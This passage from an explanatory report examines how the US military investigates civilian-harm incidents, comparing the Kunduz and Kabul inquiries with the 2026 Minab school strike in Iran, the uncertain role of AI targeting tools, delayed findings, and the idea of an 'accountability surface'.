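| Administrative investigation | A commander | What happened and why, on the balance of the evidence | Reprimand, removal from command, retraining, new procedures |
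| Inspector general's review | A service secretary or the defense secretary | Much the same, but from outside the units involved | Recommendations to people who can impose discipline |
| Safety investigation | A commander or a service's safety authorities | How to prevent the next accident | Repairs and new procedures; confidential statements are not for use in discipline |
| Criminal investigation | Military investigators, often after a commander's report | Whether there is evidence of an offence | A court-martial, a lesser penalty or no charge |
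| Congressional inquiry | A committee | What lawmakers and the public should know | Hearings, subpoenas, new laws or withheld money |

A commander who orders an administrative investigation also decides what to do with its recommendations. This is efficient for routine matters such as a vehicle accident, but it creates a conflict of interest when the commander's own target list, or the speed at which staff had to work through it, may have been part of the cause. An investigating officer from another command can find facts without protecting colleagues, but the report still goes back to the commander who ordered it. The capacity to investigate has also shrunk. Just Security's article reports that the Trump administration significantly cut the resources for civilian harm assessments and after-action reviews.

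### Kunduz and Kabul

The inquiries into two earlier American disasters show how the system treats ordinary human error, since neither found that AI had played a part.

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had meant to hit a building a few hundred metres away. US Central Command, which then oversaw US operations in Afghanistan, published a redacted version of its investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and an electronic link to headquarters had failed in flight. After the aircraft moved to avoid a suspected missile, the coordinates led the crew to an open field, so they chose a nearby building, the hospital, because it fitted a verbal description of the target. When the aircraft returned to its original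 orbit, the coordinates matched the right building, but the crew kept their sensors on the hospital.

The investigators concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received penalties ranging from retraining and reprimands to removal from command, but nobody faced a court-martial.

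On 29 August 2021, a drone crew in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, mistook the water containers in it for explosives, and struck it. Just Security reports that the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias (the habit of fitting new facts to an existing belief) and poor communication, but found no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time. He left discipline to the chain of command, and in December the defense secretary accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

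The military had hours of video from the Kabul drone strike and could trace the mistake almost minute by minute. This record did not lead to more accountability, because the people who could impose it decided that honest errors did not deserve punishment. That decision may have been fair to the drone crew, but it left no one accountable for a process in which so many people shared a false belief for eight hours.

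### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The Public's Radio, an American station, reported that satellite images suggested precision weapons had also hit other buildings in the complex, including a clinic.

Counts of the dead differ. In the first weeks, American news organisations reported at least 165 or at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media reported 182, comprising 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT, a local station. In late November O'Connor gave a figure of 156 civilians, 120 of them children. In all of these accounts, most of the dead were children.

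The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong, although President Trump at first suggested otherwise. The missile was a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 11 March, a preliminary military investigation had found that American forces carried out the attack, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). More than 120 days later, the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

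The best-supported explanation is outdated information. Investigators believed Central Command's officers had used it to produce the coordinates, according to a New York Times report summarised in TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*. CNN's sources said the Americans had believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. This fits Kevin Baker's account, in which the school had once been part of a Guard compound.

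In a later CNN report, described in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources said that staff had ignored repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were alerts built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has published nothing that would confirm or refute their account.

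If the software did prompt the user to make another check, the legal criticism is stronger. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A commander can sometimes reply that another check was not feasible, but that is harder to argue when the target was a fixed building, the attacker chose the day, and the software had prompted the check. Ignoring the prompt would still not prove the intent that a war crime normally requires.

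### What is known about the role of AI

No official finding has attributed the strike to AI, though American forces certainly used AI in the campaign. The Pentagon's chief AI officer swore in a court filing, quoted in Just Security's article on civilian protection, that a government version of Grok, xAI's language model, had contributed to work in Maven that helped forces deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". This does not show that AI was used on this school's file.

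Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported that investigators looked into the possibility, including the role of Maven. O'Connor writes that media reports citing American officials listed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings among the causes. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell what "over-reliance on AI" refers to.

AI may or may not have helped select the site, and the records would differ in each case. An analyst may have put the site on a target list years ago, and AI might have had nothing to do with it. The nomination would then carry an old date and a person's name. An official told CNN that the failures went back years, which fits this version best, but that is an inference. Or software may have picked the site out of the old data in 2026 or moved it up the list, which a log of outputs and rankings should show.

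The pace of the campaign is a third possible explanation. If AI elsewhere in the headquarters produced so many targets that nobody had time to recheck old ones, it contributed to the strike without making any error about the school. Investigators could not tell this from the log for one target. They would need to know how many files each person handled that week and how many alerts people dismissed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". The word "expediency" would fit that explanation, but officers have also skipped checks in wars without AI.

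According to CNN, software gave a correct warning and people disregarded it, much as the Vincennes crew reportedly did in 1988. This differs from the usual account of automation bias, in which people trust software too much.

### The investigation and the September hearing

The military opened a formal investigation in March and planned to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The findings reached Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the subsequent delay was due to the need for further investigation, because the failures involved several layers and several years. That is a reasonable explanation, but it is less persuasive given CNN's report, summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, that the military had delayed a related intelligence review.

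Congress had only weak ways to hurry the Pentagon. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) describes an attempt by senators in June to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over the investigation. That month, a draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) called for an unclassified report on whether AI systems had made errors or selected targets without human confirmation. These are the right questions to ask about Minab, and a public answer would have settled much. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported another demand for the findings in July.

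The testimony on the limits of human approval that Oliverio reported on 16 September appears to have come from the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but cannot send bills to the floor. The hearing covered military AI and human rights in general, including decision support and the loss of meaningful human control. The five listed witnesses, including Feldstein, came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so although witnesses could explain why approval is a weak safeguard, nobody who had approved the Minab strike had to answer for it there.

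Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, 271 days after the strike, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased. The public received the main findings on Kabul after 66 days and the redacted Kunduz report after 209 days.

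### The accountability surface

*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024) defines the accountability surface as the degree to which the people involved in using force can be held accountable for undue harm. The term is analogous to a computer's "attack surface" in cybersecurity, which is the extent to which hackers can get at it. Many decisions lead up to one attack, and a military can apply accountability or fail to at each of them. Holland Michel would ask whether any new tool expands or contracts the accountability surface. This is a better question than whether a human or a machine made the decision, which is the focus of most discussion of Minab.

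The table applies the idea to the Minab strike. The first column lists decisions inferred from how targeting normally works, except where the second column gives reporting about the strike.

| Earlier decision | What is publicly known | Who could be asked |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the site as military and leaving the record unchanged | Officials blame outdated data | The intelligence offices that kept the record |
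| Deciding how often to recheck old targets | Existing standards called for rechecks before operations in a crisis | Whoever set or waived the schedule |
| Going ahead despite the alerts | Three anonymous sources say it happened | Whoever dismissed the alerts, and whoever allowed that |
| Choosing how many targets to strike on the first day | More than 1,000 | Senior commanders and political leaders |
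| Bringing AI into the targeting work | Forces used it in the campaign; its role here is unknown | Those who accepted the tools and set the staffing |
| Approving the strike | No name or reasons published | The engagement authority |
| Launching the missile | A Tomahawk | The crew, who probably had little beyond the coordinates |

Holland Michel worries that automation narrows what people can be held accountable for, because everyone involved has an excuse when an error that nobody could have noticed passes from one stage to the next.

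If the reporting is right, those excuses look weak at Minab, because the error was an old record, which is easy to understand, and the software had flagged it. By that measure, the platform made it easier to hold someone accountable, since a particular person has to act on an alert or decline to. In practice, there has so far been almost no basis for doing so, because the public has no findings and no names.

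The metaphor provides no unit of measurement, and a longer list of decisions does not by itself make anyone more accountable. Holland Michel concedes that more points of human contact may make it harder to work out who is responsible. The policy brief's practical advice is more useful than the metaphor. Before fielding a tool, a force should map how the system and its users might fail and ask of each failure, "With whom would the buck stop?" For an alert about old intelligence, the answer could have been one named officer per shift, who alone could dismiss it and had to write down why. If the Pentagon's platform recorded who dismissed the alerts on the Minab file, investigators could have had those names within days.
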